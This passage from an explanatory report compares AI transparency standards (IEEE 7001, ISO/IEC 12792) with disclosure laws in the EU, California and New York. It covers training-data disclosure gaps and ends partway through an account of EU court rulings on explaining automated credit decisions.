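Transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption, so the drafters made it measurable by writing each level as a requirement that a system either meets or doesn't. To test level 2 for investigators, an assessor would check for a log with dated entries for sensor inputs, commands and outputs. The standard does not specify how a company must build the log.

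According to *IEEE P7001*, the working group set level 1 at what well-designed systems already had or could easily provide. It deliberately made the higher levels harder, and some relied on techniques that researchers were still developing. In 2021, a robot that could answer "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art.

Language models can now answer either question fluently, which makes the feature much easier to provide, but their answers may be false. A false answer would fail the standard's definition, which requires honesty, but an assessor who checked only that the robot answers would not notice. True answers can also differ. The lender's two letters are both truthful, though one names income and the other debt, and either would show that the lender has a way of answering "why".

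### A toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

The drafters worked through two fictional examples: an assessment of an existing product and a specification that a company writes before designing a new one.

RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear that talks through a cloud-based chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might believe the toy cares for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might break into it. The toy also had no data log, which made it almost impossible to investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the toy's maker has since added one.

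nextVac makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to develop one for hospitals and care homes. It visits healthcare facilities to find out what they need, and then sets the levels of transparency that the new cleaner must reach.

| Audience | RoboTED: levels reached | nextVac: levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2: a manual for parents that covers the risks; an interactive online guide | 1, 2: a manual on use and maintenance; an interactive online guide |
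| General public | 1: the toy announces that it is a robot when it wakes up | 1, 2: lights and sounds show what the cleaner is doing; physical cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
| Certifiers | 2: a safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: the same, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2: a log of inputs, commands and outputs | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
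| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

Suppose RoboTED says something that terrifies a child. Its log would show what the toy heard and did, but not why the chatbot produced those words. Recording the reasons would require level 4. But the drafters point out that some explanations could reveal personal information about the child who owns the toy, so the maker can't simply aim for the highest level everywhere.

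nextVac has to justify the levels that it leaves out as well as those it includes. It doesn't require "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds are enough to indicate. It doesn't require a log of reasons because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. If nextVac later adds software that learns from each hospital, anyone who has read the specification can see that this justification no longer holds.

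### One level for one audience

A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one audience. RoboTED would comply if it had only a manual. If the scale for each of the five audiences runs from 0 to 5, there are 6^5 = 7,776 possible sets of grades, and all of them comply except 0 for every audience.

The drafters say a company should report its system's transparency levels for each audience and the evidence for them, because saying only that the system complies would be misleading. They accept that the minimum might be adequate for some harmless and limited uses, but they expect safety-critical systems to need more. They advise choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, so the standard doesn't determine how much transparency is enough.

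### Why the levels should not be added

A hospital comparing twenty robots might prefer a single score for each robot over five separate grades, and the obvious way to calculate that score is to add the grades.

Two hypothetical systems can both total 10 with very different grades. For certifiers, investigators, users, the public and lawyers, in that order, system A scores 5-5-0-0-0 and system B scores 2-2-2-2-2. A gives certifiers and investigators everything the standard describes, but it has no user manual and doesn't identify itself as a machine. B provides something for every audience, but its log doesn't record any decisions. The total doesn't show these differences, and 651 different sets of grades add up to 10.

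Adding is also wrong in principle because the levels are ordered grades, not quantities. Level 4 is higher than level 3, but nothing in the scale makes the step from 3 to 4 the same size as the step from 0 to 1. The numbers only record the order, so any other increasing numbers would do equally well. Here are the totals under three sets of labels:

| Labels for levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Total for A | Total for B |
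|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 32 | 10 |
| 0, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 18 | 30 |

A has the higher total under one set of labels and B under another, even though neither system has changed and the levels are in the same order. Averages have the same problem, since the average is the total divided by five.

Even if the steps on each scale were equal, someone would have to decide how many levels of transparency for users are worth one level for investigators. That depends on whose needs matter more for the system in question. A weighted score makes this decision visible but still requires someone to make it.

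Some comparisons don't require adding up the levels. nextVac's required levels equal or exceed RoboTED's for every audience, so its specification is more demanding overall. A hospital can also set a minimum for each audience, such as level 3 for investigators and level 2 for users, and reject any robot that misses one. The hospital can't use either method to determine whether A is more transparent than B, and I don't think that question has an answer until someone says what the transparency is for.

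### The missing purpose

The drafters had the same problem when they wrote the levels. For some audiences, they found it hard to foresee why people might want transparency. Without a known purpose, it was hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance.

Accident investigators have a clear purpose, to find out why an accident happened, and the drafters could use aircraft flight recorders as a model. The general public's purpose is much less clear. A woman who passes a delivery robot may want to know whether it is filming her, whether it will stop for her, or whether her city should allow such robots at all, and she would need different information for each.

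*IEEE P7001* lists five other difficulties. The field was young, so the working group found it hard to judge what was practical to require, especially for neural networks. Its members discussed whether a plain log was enough or whether people also needed an explanation, which might be easier to use but could introduce errors or bias. They also had to consider whether to present information as text, speech, diagrams or something else. The drafters cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. Finally, transparency can conflict with other aims, particularly security and privacy.

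The standard's breadth made all of this harder. Each requirement had to be general enough to apply to both a drone and a medical diagnosis program, but precise enough for an assessor to answer yes or no. The drafters hoped others would write more detailed versions for particular fields, such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles.

### A list instead of a scale

ISO/IEC 12792 avoids the problem of setting levels. Its introduction defines transparency as the property of a system that stakeholders *receive* relevant information about it (ISO/IEC, 2025). A later clause requires only that appropriate information is *available* to them. A document on a company's website can meet the second condition even if no customer ever sees it. Unlike the IEEE definition, neither version mentions honesty.

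The standard is a taxonomy, a classification of information into groups. It has four main parts:

- **Context:** the system's relation to society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs.
- **System:** governance, risk management, intended purposes, capabilities, limitations, inputs and outputs, logging and performance.
- **Model:** the type of technology, the algorithm, how the developer built the model, the data and hardware it used, and how correct the model's results are.
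- **Dataset:** where the data came from, their properties and biases, and how people prepared and maintain them.

The system part has separate, adjacent entries for capabilities and functional limitations under the heading "Applicability", along with intended purposes, recommended uses and precluded uses. Describing capabilities and limitations at the system level makes sense because the same model can be adequate in a product that drafts letters and dangerous in one that recommends drug doses.

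Companies can combine documentation from several sources. In ISO/IEC's example, a developer releases a general-purpose model and documents both the model and its recommended uses. Another organisation builds the model into a product and writes its own system-level documentation. It refers readers to the developer's documentation for the model, and may discard any of the developer's system-level information that it considers irrelevant. Discarding advice about uses that the product doesn't involve, as in the example, seems harmless, but the same part of the taxonomy also includes the developer's account of the model's limitations. The second organisation therefore has to judge which of the model's known failures still matter, and if it judges badly, its customers may never hear about the ones that do.

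No single item has to apply to every system. For example, ISO/IEC says a company need not release proprietary source code. Revealing how much data labellers earned might conflict with their privacy, and a developer can't compare a new kind of system with existing alternatives. An organisation may also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure and set the level of transparency appropriate for its use case. The draft, ISO/IEC (2024), listed no separate clause on these constraints in its contents.

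The list would be a useful reminder for the lender to cover its formula in the model part, its past loan records in the dataset part, and the purpose and performance of the whole scoring system in the system part. But the list wouldn't settle whether the lender should publish the formula, or how much detail to give. Under "functional limitations", one lender could write that its scores are sometimes wrong, while another could give error rates for each age group. Both would have filled in the heading, so a customer would need a separate rule to show that the first answer was inadequate.

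Listing items has advantages, however. A buyer can compare a supplier's documentation with the taxonomy and ask why something is missing. ISO and IEC also intend the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards. The project description on the AI Standards Hub suggested adding forms for particular stakeholders, similar to Google's model cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which are templates for describing a model or system. The final standard has an annex of example templates. A separate document, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers explainability, including explanation methods and the goals of different stakeholders.

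### Broader definitions and a newer approach

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses a broader definition. In *Transparency of AI Systems*, Müller, Lazar and Heck define transparency as providing information about a system's entire life cycle and its ecosystem. This information should enable all stakeholders to assess the system according to their own needs and objectives. The life cycle runs from planning to decommissioning, and the ecosystem includes the provider, the development process and the supply chain. For example, a buyer might want to know whether a company outside the EU runs the system, because data protection may differ there.

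The BSI kept the definition general so that new technology would not make it obsolete. Müller and colleagues let each stakeholder decide how much weight to give each piece of information, but they insist that a description of a system's capabilities also cover its limitations. The definition is too open for an assessor to use it alone to pass or fail a product.

It also needs a purpose before anyone can apply it. Müller and colleagues recommend disclosing as much as necessary but no more, especially where security is at stake. A provider can't reconcile that limit with disclosing information about the *entire* life cycle until it knows what its audience has to decide. They also warn of "pseudo-transparency", where a company markets an opaque system as transparent. As a remedy, they suggest an official label with criteria that people can verify.

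Official documents disagree about what such criteria should cover. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven documents, including the EU's AI Act, on 24 criteria. No two conceptions of transparency were fully compatible. All seven documents treated transparency as specific to an audience, but three defined it unclearly or not at all, and only two clearly addressed regulators. The comparison marks many entries "unclear" because the documents were ambiguous. Neither IEEE 7001 nor ISO/IEC 12792 was among the seven.

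Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues (2026) write in *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, a German DIN specification published in August, that transparency should help people make informed decisions about using a system and is not an end in itself. The specification's contents list sets out eight guiding questions, including why someone needs the information, who should provide it to whom, and at what stage of the life cycle. A company then works out its requirements for each application, so the specification doesn't have to cover every purpose in advance.

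*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) makes the related criticism that treating transparency as an objective property of a system in isolation leads to token disclosures unconnected to any purpose. It also argues that not all systems can answer all questions. For instance, if the lender's system doesn't store the data it used for each decision, documentation can't later show which income figure it used for a particular applicant.

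### Adoption by standards bodies and by companies

Standards bodies have been quick to adopt ISO/IEC 12792. The European committee approved it without changes, and its members in 34 countries had until May 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. Estonia's edition took effect in December 2025, according to EVS (2025), the country's standards body. DIN (2026) lists a German edition from July 2026, and Oman approved an edition in June 2026. Adoption is weak evidence of demand, because the European committee's rules require its members to adopt the standard whether or not any company intends to use it.

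IEEE 7001 was published in March 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub's entry for the standard, and is free to read. IEEE (2023) said that it offers such standards free to encourage their use, whereas ISO/IEC sells 12792 for 181 Swiss francs. The IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes 7001 as complementing the association's certification work, so a buyer cannot learn from a certificate alone what level a system has reached for each audience.

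There is much less evidence that developers use either standard. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for auditors, cites IEEE 7001 only in connection with its general category of transparency and explainability. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) maps its 20 indicators to five outside frameworks, but not to IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 12792. Two papers can't show how common the standards are in industry. Better evidence would be published assessments of real products, in the form the drafters used for RoboTED, with records an outsider could check.

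Such assessments would also test claims that a standard can only define. IEEE 7001 defines what a manufacturer means by claiming level 4 for accident investigators, but investigators have to use the log to find out whether the recorded reasons are true and whether they help anyone explain an accident. Companies can ignore both IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 12792 unless a law or contract requires them, and the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation for ISO/IEC 12792.

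## Laws that say what developers must disclose

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require transparency about AI systems, and most of their requirements concern design disclosure. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It requires different disclosures for different audiences, and the public receives the least detail.

### Instructions for the buyer of a high-risk system

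The AI Act imposes heavy duties on those who develop or use systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The central requirement of *Article 13*, as published online by the European Commission, is that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This defines transparency by its purpose rather than by a fixed level, much as Creel and Bryson recommend. The provider must also ensure an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", judged by whether it helps the provider and deployer meet their other duties under the act. A score that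 the bank's staff can't interpret would presumably fail, but the article doesn't state how well they have to understand it.

The article is more definite about the instructions that come with the system. They must cover its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, anything known or foreseeable that could lower that accuracy, and the risks of foreseeable misuse. But the software company has to report how the system performs for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and to describe any features that help explain an output only "where applicable".

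The bank receives all of this information. A refused applicant has no right to it under Article 13 and has to rely on Article 86 of the act and data protection law for an explanation.

### Telling the public that AI is present

Article 50 covers notices to the public. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design chatbots and similar systems to inform people that they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, and about AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or edited. They must also tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.

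A person who reads such a notice learns nothing about the system's data or error rate. But anyone can open a chatbot and check for the notice, while most of the act's other disclosures are much harder for an outsider to verify.

The guidelines cover borderline cases, such as spelling and grammar correction, which is exempt. They aren't binding, and the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, companies that breach the article risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small businesses.

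### Three accounts of one model

The act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. These are roughly what researchers call foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must prepare technical documentation for regulators, shorter documentation for companies that build the model into their own products, and a public summary of the training content. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

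artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents of the regulators' version, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* gives those of the version for other companies. Together with Article 53, they divide the information like this:

| Information | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, number of parameters, licence | Yes | Yes | Not required |
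| Training data | Type, origin and cleaning; number of data points; how the provider obtained and selected them; checks for bias | Type, origin and cleaning | A "sufficiently detailed summary" |
| Training methods and reasons for key design choices | Yes | Not listed | Not required |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed | Not required |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Not listed | Yes | Not required |
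| Test results | Yes, with much more detail for models that pose "systemic risk" | Not listed | Not required |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Models with "systemic risk" are the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

Companies that build on a model need to know where it fails, but Annex XII has no entry for known failures or test results. Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring documentation that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A provider that completed every line of the annex but did not disclose a serious weakness would therefore still breach the article, though the company that needed the information might have trouble discovering the breach.

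The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, turns the two annexes into a form. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this Model Documentation Form covers topics including the model's properties, permitted uses, training process, data, and energy consumption. The form shows which of the AI Office, national authorities, and companies building on the model each item is for. Under the commitment reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories give those companies the relevant items, but the AI Office has to request its items. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office, and can do so only when they strictly need the information.

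A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), such a company's commitments cover only the modification. Anyone who wants to understand the modified model therefore has to read both companies' documentation.

Article 53 also exempts many open-source models from both sets of documentation if their developers publish the parameters and information on the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Exempt developers must still publish a summary of the training content, but they don't have to tell regulators how they cleaned the data or how many data points they used. Publishing the parameters doesn't reveal either, as the debate over the Open Source AI Definition showed.

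### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The high-risk rules, including Article 13, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which came into force on 27 July. The dates below come from that law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

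| Date | Disclosure duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, for notices to the public; the Commission can also start enforcing Article 53 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 13, for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
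| 2 August 2028 | Article 13, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Article 50 applies in full as of December 2026, while Article 13 does not yet apply to anyone. Article 53 applies to new models, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the companies.

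Some systems may remain exempt from Article 13 for much longer. Under the amended transition rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. For example, if the software company sells its first credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks without Article 13 instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

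### Who checks in Europe

The AI Office checks whether providers of general-purpose models comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers since August 2026: it can demand documents, examine a model directly, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model and believes its provider has withheld required information can complain to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

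The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical "compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice for the most advanced models. The Office plans to use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. These dialogues could get useful information from companies quickly, but they are private, so outsiders learn little from them. Formal decisions on AI *systems* under the AI Office's supervision would be more visible, because the Digital Omnibus requires the Office to publish them.

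Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. The Office can inspect a company's premises, order the company to explain a system and make it preserve data. A company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. If the Office requests information by formal decision, the company must reply. National authorities still supervise some systems used by financial institutions, so a bank's credit-scoring system may have a different supervisor from the chatbot on its website.

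### California and New York

American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

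With each new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

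SB 53 builds on the existing practice of publishing safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and describes most risk management as still voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework and follow it, but the developer still chooses most of the commitments and can change them later if it publishes the change and a justification. A cautious company may therefore face more legal risk than one that promises little.

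New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

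California's other law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must state the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the law.

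The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early version required "a description" of the data, but legislators changed this to a high-level summary after companies objected that they would have to reveal trade secrets. Legislators also replaced exact numbers with ranges and narrowed the law to generative AI, although the California Labor Federation had supported the bill out of concern about systems that assess workers and job applicants. As a result, the law does not cover conventional models that rank job applicants or score borrowers.

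xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block AB 2013. In its complaint, it argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments to the US constitution. It added that the law doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit, so that its competitors would be the ones to gain. Shen and colleagues, who support data transparency, think xAI has identified a real weakness there.

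The laws compare as follows:

| Law | What developers disclose | To whom | In what detail | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk system's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | Deployers | Listed items, some only "when appropriate" | Mostly national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 50 | That AI is present or made the content | The public | A notice or mark | National authorities and the AI Office |
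| AI Act, Article 53 | A model's design, data, testing and use | Regulators, companies building on it, the public | Most for regulators, least for the public | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | The public; the state for incidents | Developer largely decides | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework, incidents | The public; the state for incidents | Developer largely decides | State oversight office and attorney general |
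| AB 2013 | Training data | The public | High-level summary | No agency assigned |

The audience for a disclosure affects how detailed it is. Regulators must keep the documentation they receive under Article 53 confidential, so the EU can require facts that a company would not publish. Under AB 2013, all disclosures are public, so a developer's rivals and the lawyers of anyone whose work it copied can read them. This gives the developer a strong reason to be vague.

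### From a description of the data to the data

Shen and colleagues analyse how far such summaries can achieve legislators' goals. They first sort data transparency into levels by what the developer provides.

| Level | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|
| 1a: Dataset information | A description of the contents: size, sources, personal or copyrighted material, cleaning |
| 1b: Supply chain information | A description of how the developer obtained the data: collection, consent, licences, suppliers, workers |
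| 2a: Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the data |
| 2b: Subset access | Part of the data, or samples from it |
| 2c: Full access | All the data |

Someone with full access can also produce the descriptions and answer the membership questions.

The levels show what Shen and colleagues call the *specification gap*, the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. A shopper who wants to avoid every model trained on personal data needs only a truthful description at level 1a. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel needs membership access, and an auditor judging whether data represent a population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. European authorities will be able to demand the datasets behind high-risk systems, but customers and journalists will not.

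More data would not meet every goal either. A bank's loan records might contain few young borrowers, and the model's supplier could correct for this by giving each of them more weight in training. Another supplier could use representative data and still produce a biased model. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, so a legislator who cares about bias also needs information about the model's results.

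### Finding out whether a developer used your data

Suppose a nurse has blogged about her illness under her own name for ten years. She wants to know whether a chatbot's developer trained its model on her posts.

The nurse begins with the summaries posted under AB 2013. OpenAI says it uses publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users and its own trainers. Google has posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it acknowledges that some datasets include personal information. Anthropic gives the most detail of the three, including how it acquires and processes data. She can learn from these level 1 disclosures that a developer used somebody's personal information, but not whether it used hers.

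The EU's public summary helps her a little more. The Commission's template includes a list of the web domains from which the developer took the most content. For a large developer, the list covers only the top 10% of domains, which are unlikely to include a small personal blog. Even if her domain appeared, the developer might have filtered out her posts before training.

Her question needs level 2a, where she would submit a post and receive a yes or no. Shen and colleagues say that no current policy mandates this, which is slightly too strong because European data protection law already gives people a right to ask whether an organisation is processing their personal data. But the laws written for AI require disclosure only at levels 1a and 1b, and neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act's public summary requires a developer to offer such a search.

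A search would also need a definition of a match. The simplest is an identical run of words in the training data. If the developer's cleaning program had corrected a spelling mistake or removed the nurse's name, a search for the original sentence could return "no" even though the model had learned from the rest of the post. A looser search would find altered copies and translations, but would also match posts by other patients who had described the same symptoms in similar words.

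Then she has to decide whether to believe the answer. She could ask the chatbot to continue one of her posts, and a long, exact continuation would be some evidence that it was trained on the post. But models can learn from a document without being able to repeat it, so a failure would show very little. Researchers also have statistical tests that compare the probability a model assigns to a given text with the probability it assigns to texts it was not trained on. Shen and colleagues think these tests need more work before people can rely on them, particularly because models can sometimes produce, word for word, a passage that was not in their training data.

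She could also plant a *canary*, a unique string of text that she can look for later. If she hides the same random ten-digit number in every post and a model without web access later completes it from the surrounding words, the chance of guessing it correctly is one in ten billion. The method works only if the number survives the developer's data cleaning and the model remembers it, and doesn't help with posts that developers have already collected.

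Developers could offer stronger evidence with the cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules. A developer would publish a fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that each training step used only data from that set. But changing one comma in a text changes its fingerprint completely, so this approach has the same problem with altered copies.

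Even with a reliable "yes," whether the nurse could have her posts removed or be paid for them would depend on privacy and copyright law.

### Why food labels are a poor model

Advocates of data transparency often compare it to nutrition labels on packaged food. Shen and colleagues use this comparison to show an *enforcement gap* between what companies must disclose and what anyone ensures is accurate. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

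Disclosures about food are easier to check than disclosures about AI, because an inspector can buy a tin of soup and send it to a laboratory without the manufacturer's help. Nobody can reconstruct a training dataset from a finished model, or use the model to confirm that the developer obtained consent or paid its data workers what it reported. Regulators would often have to wait for a complaint from a worker or supplier who knew the report was false.

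AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general would need to prove thousands of violations to match the EU's fixed €15 million ceiling for fines. Private citizens can also sue, but they have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that the developer used their work.

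A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books also gives the publishers evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost it far more than a penalty for a vague summary. Shen and colleagues think it may be rational for developers to break the disclosure law. They recommend giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money, and setting larger penalties for more serious violations.

### When an accurate disclosure changes nothing

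Companies can disclose fully and truthfully and still go on as before, which Shen and colleagues call an *impact gap*. Public pressure works only if people understand the information, have a better product to switch to, and switch in large enough numbers for the company to care.

Each of these conditions can fail. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without curbing predatory lending. A reader who objects to training on news articles may find that every model that writes well was trained on them. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. When US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for firms than declaring too little. An AI developer can similarly protect itself legally by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted material,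 but an author learns almost nothing from that statement.

Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can study a long document and tell the public what matters in it. This helps with information overload more than with the lack of alternatives. If a newspaper reveals that every developer uses the same data, its readers still won't have another model to choose. Shen and colleagues also advise legislators to set a clear goal for each disclosure and require a common format, and they accept that disclosure is the wrong tool for some goals.

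### The case for open wording

There are good reasons to put phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" in a statute, even if they seem to cause these gaps. Article 13 has to cover credit scoring, recruitment and medical devices. A fixed list of test results that suited one of them would be useless for another, and a company could complete it while leaving out a failure its customers needed to know about. The broad duty in Article 53 to convey a model's limitations guards against such omissions in a way that Annex XII alone does not.

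Technology also changes faster than legislation. Shen and colleagues note that a model's abilities increasingly depend on data it generates while working on a problem, such as several attempted answers that a checking program then compares. A law that listed only facts about training datasets would not cover this generated data. Under Article 53, the Commission can amend the annexes as technology develops, and companies can use codes of practice until formal standards are ready. Experts can revise a code without amending the act itself.

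This arrangement depends on someone supplying the detail. For general-purpose models, the Commission produced a template for the public summary and the code supplied a form, so companies know which questions to answer. But following a code doesn't guarantee that a company is complying with the law. The Digital Omnibus states that the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, which companies get only by following formal European standards.

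For high-risk systems those standards weren't ready, and the EU delayed the duties on credit scoring by 16 months. In the Omnibus, the EU tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place before the new dates. If the measures are late again and the deadline holds, the bank's software supplier will have to decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means. Developers in California have already had to do this with "high-level summary", because the state didn't define the term or appoint anyone to define it.

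## Court cases on how far a decision must be explained

The laws on design disclosure do little to help someone a lender has refused. In Europe, that person has to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract with her, if a law authorises it or if she has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her ask for a human to intervene, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

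Neither article contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, which mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. The European Parliament had wanted to put such a right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They also noted that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which tell organisations what to disclose when they obtain a person's data. At that point there is usually no decision to explain, so the words could only refer to how the system works in general.

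Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if the person can use it to exercise her rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated so neatly from explaining the decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a full account of its logic, together with the person's data, also explains her result.

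### When a score counts as a decision

In lending, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22.

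A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

If only the bank had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either of them. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, and the bank could not have done so because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

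This reasoning depends on how the bank's staff use the score. If they regularly lend to people with low scores because of other evidence, the score may not be a decision, and OQ could lose her right to information about the logic. The court didn't say how often staff would have to depart from the score for that to happen. An applicant can't easily find out how often they do, because she sees only her own refusal.

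### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU said much more about the content of an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind her credit assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The score did little to explain why the operator thought she couldn't pay €10 a month.

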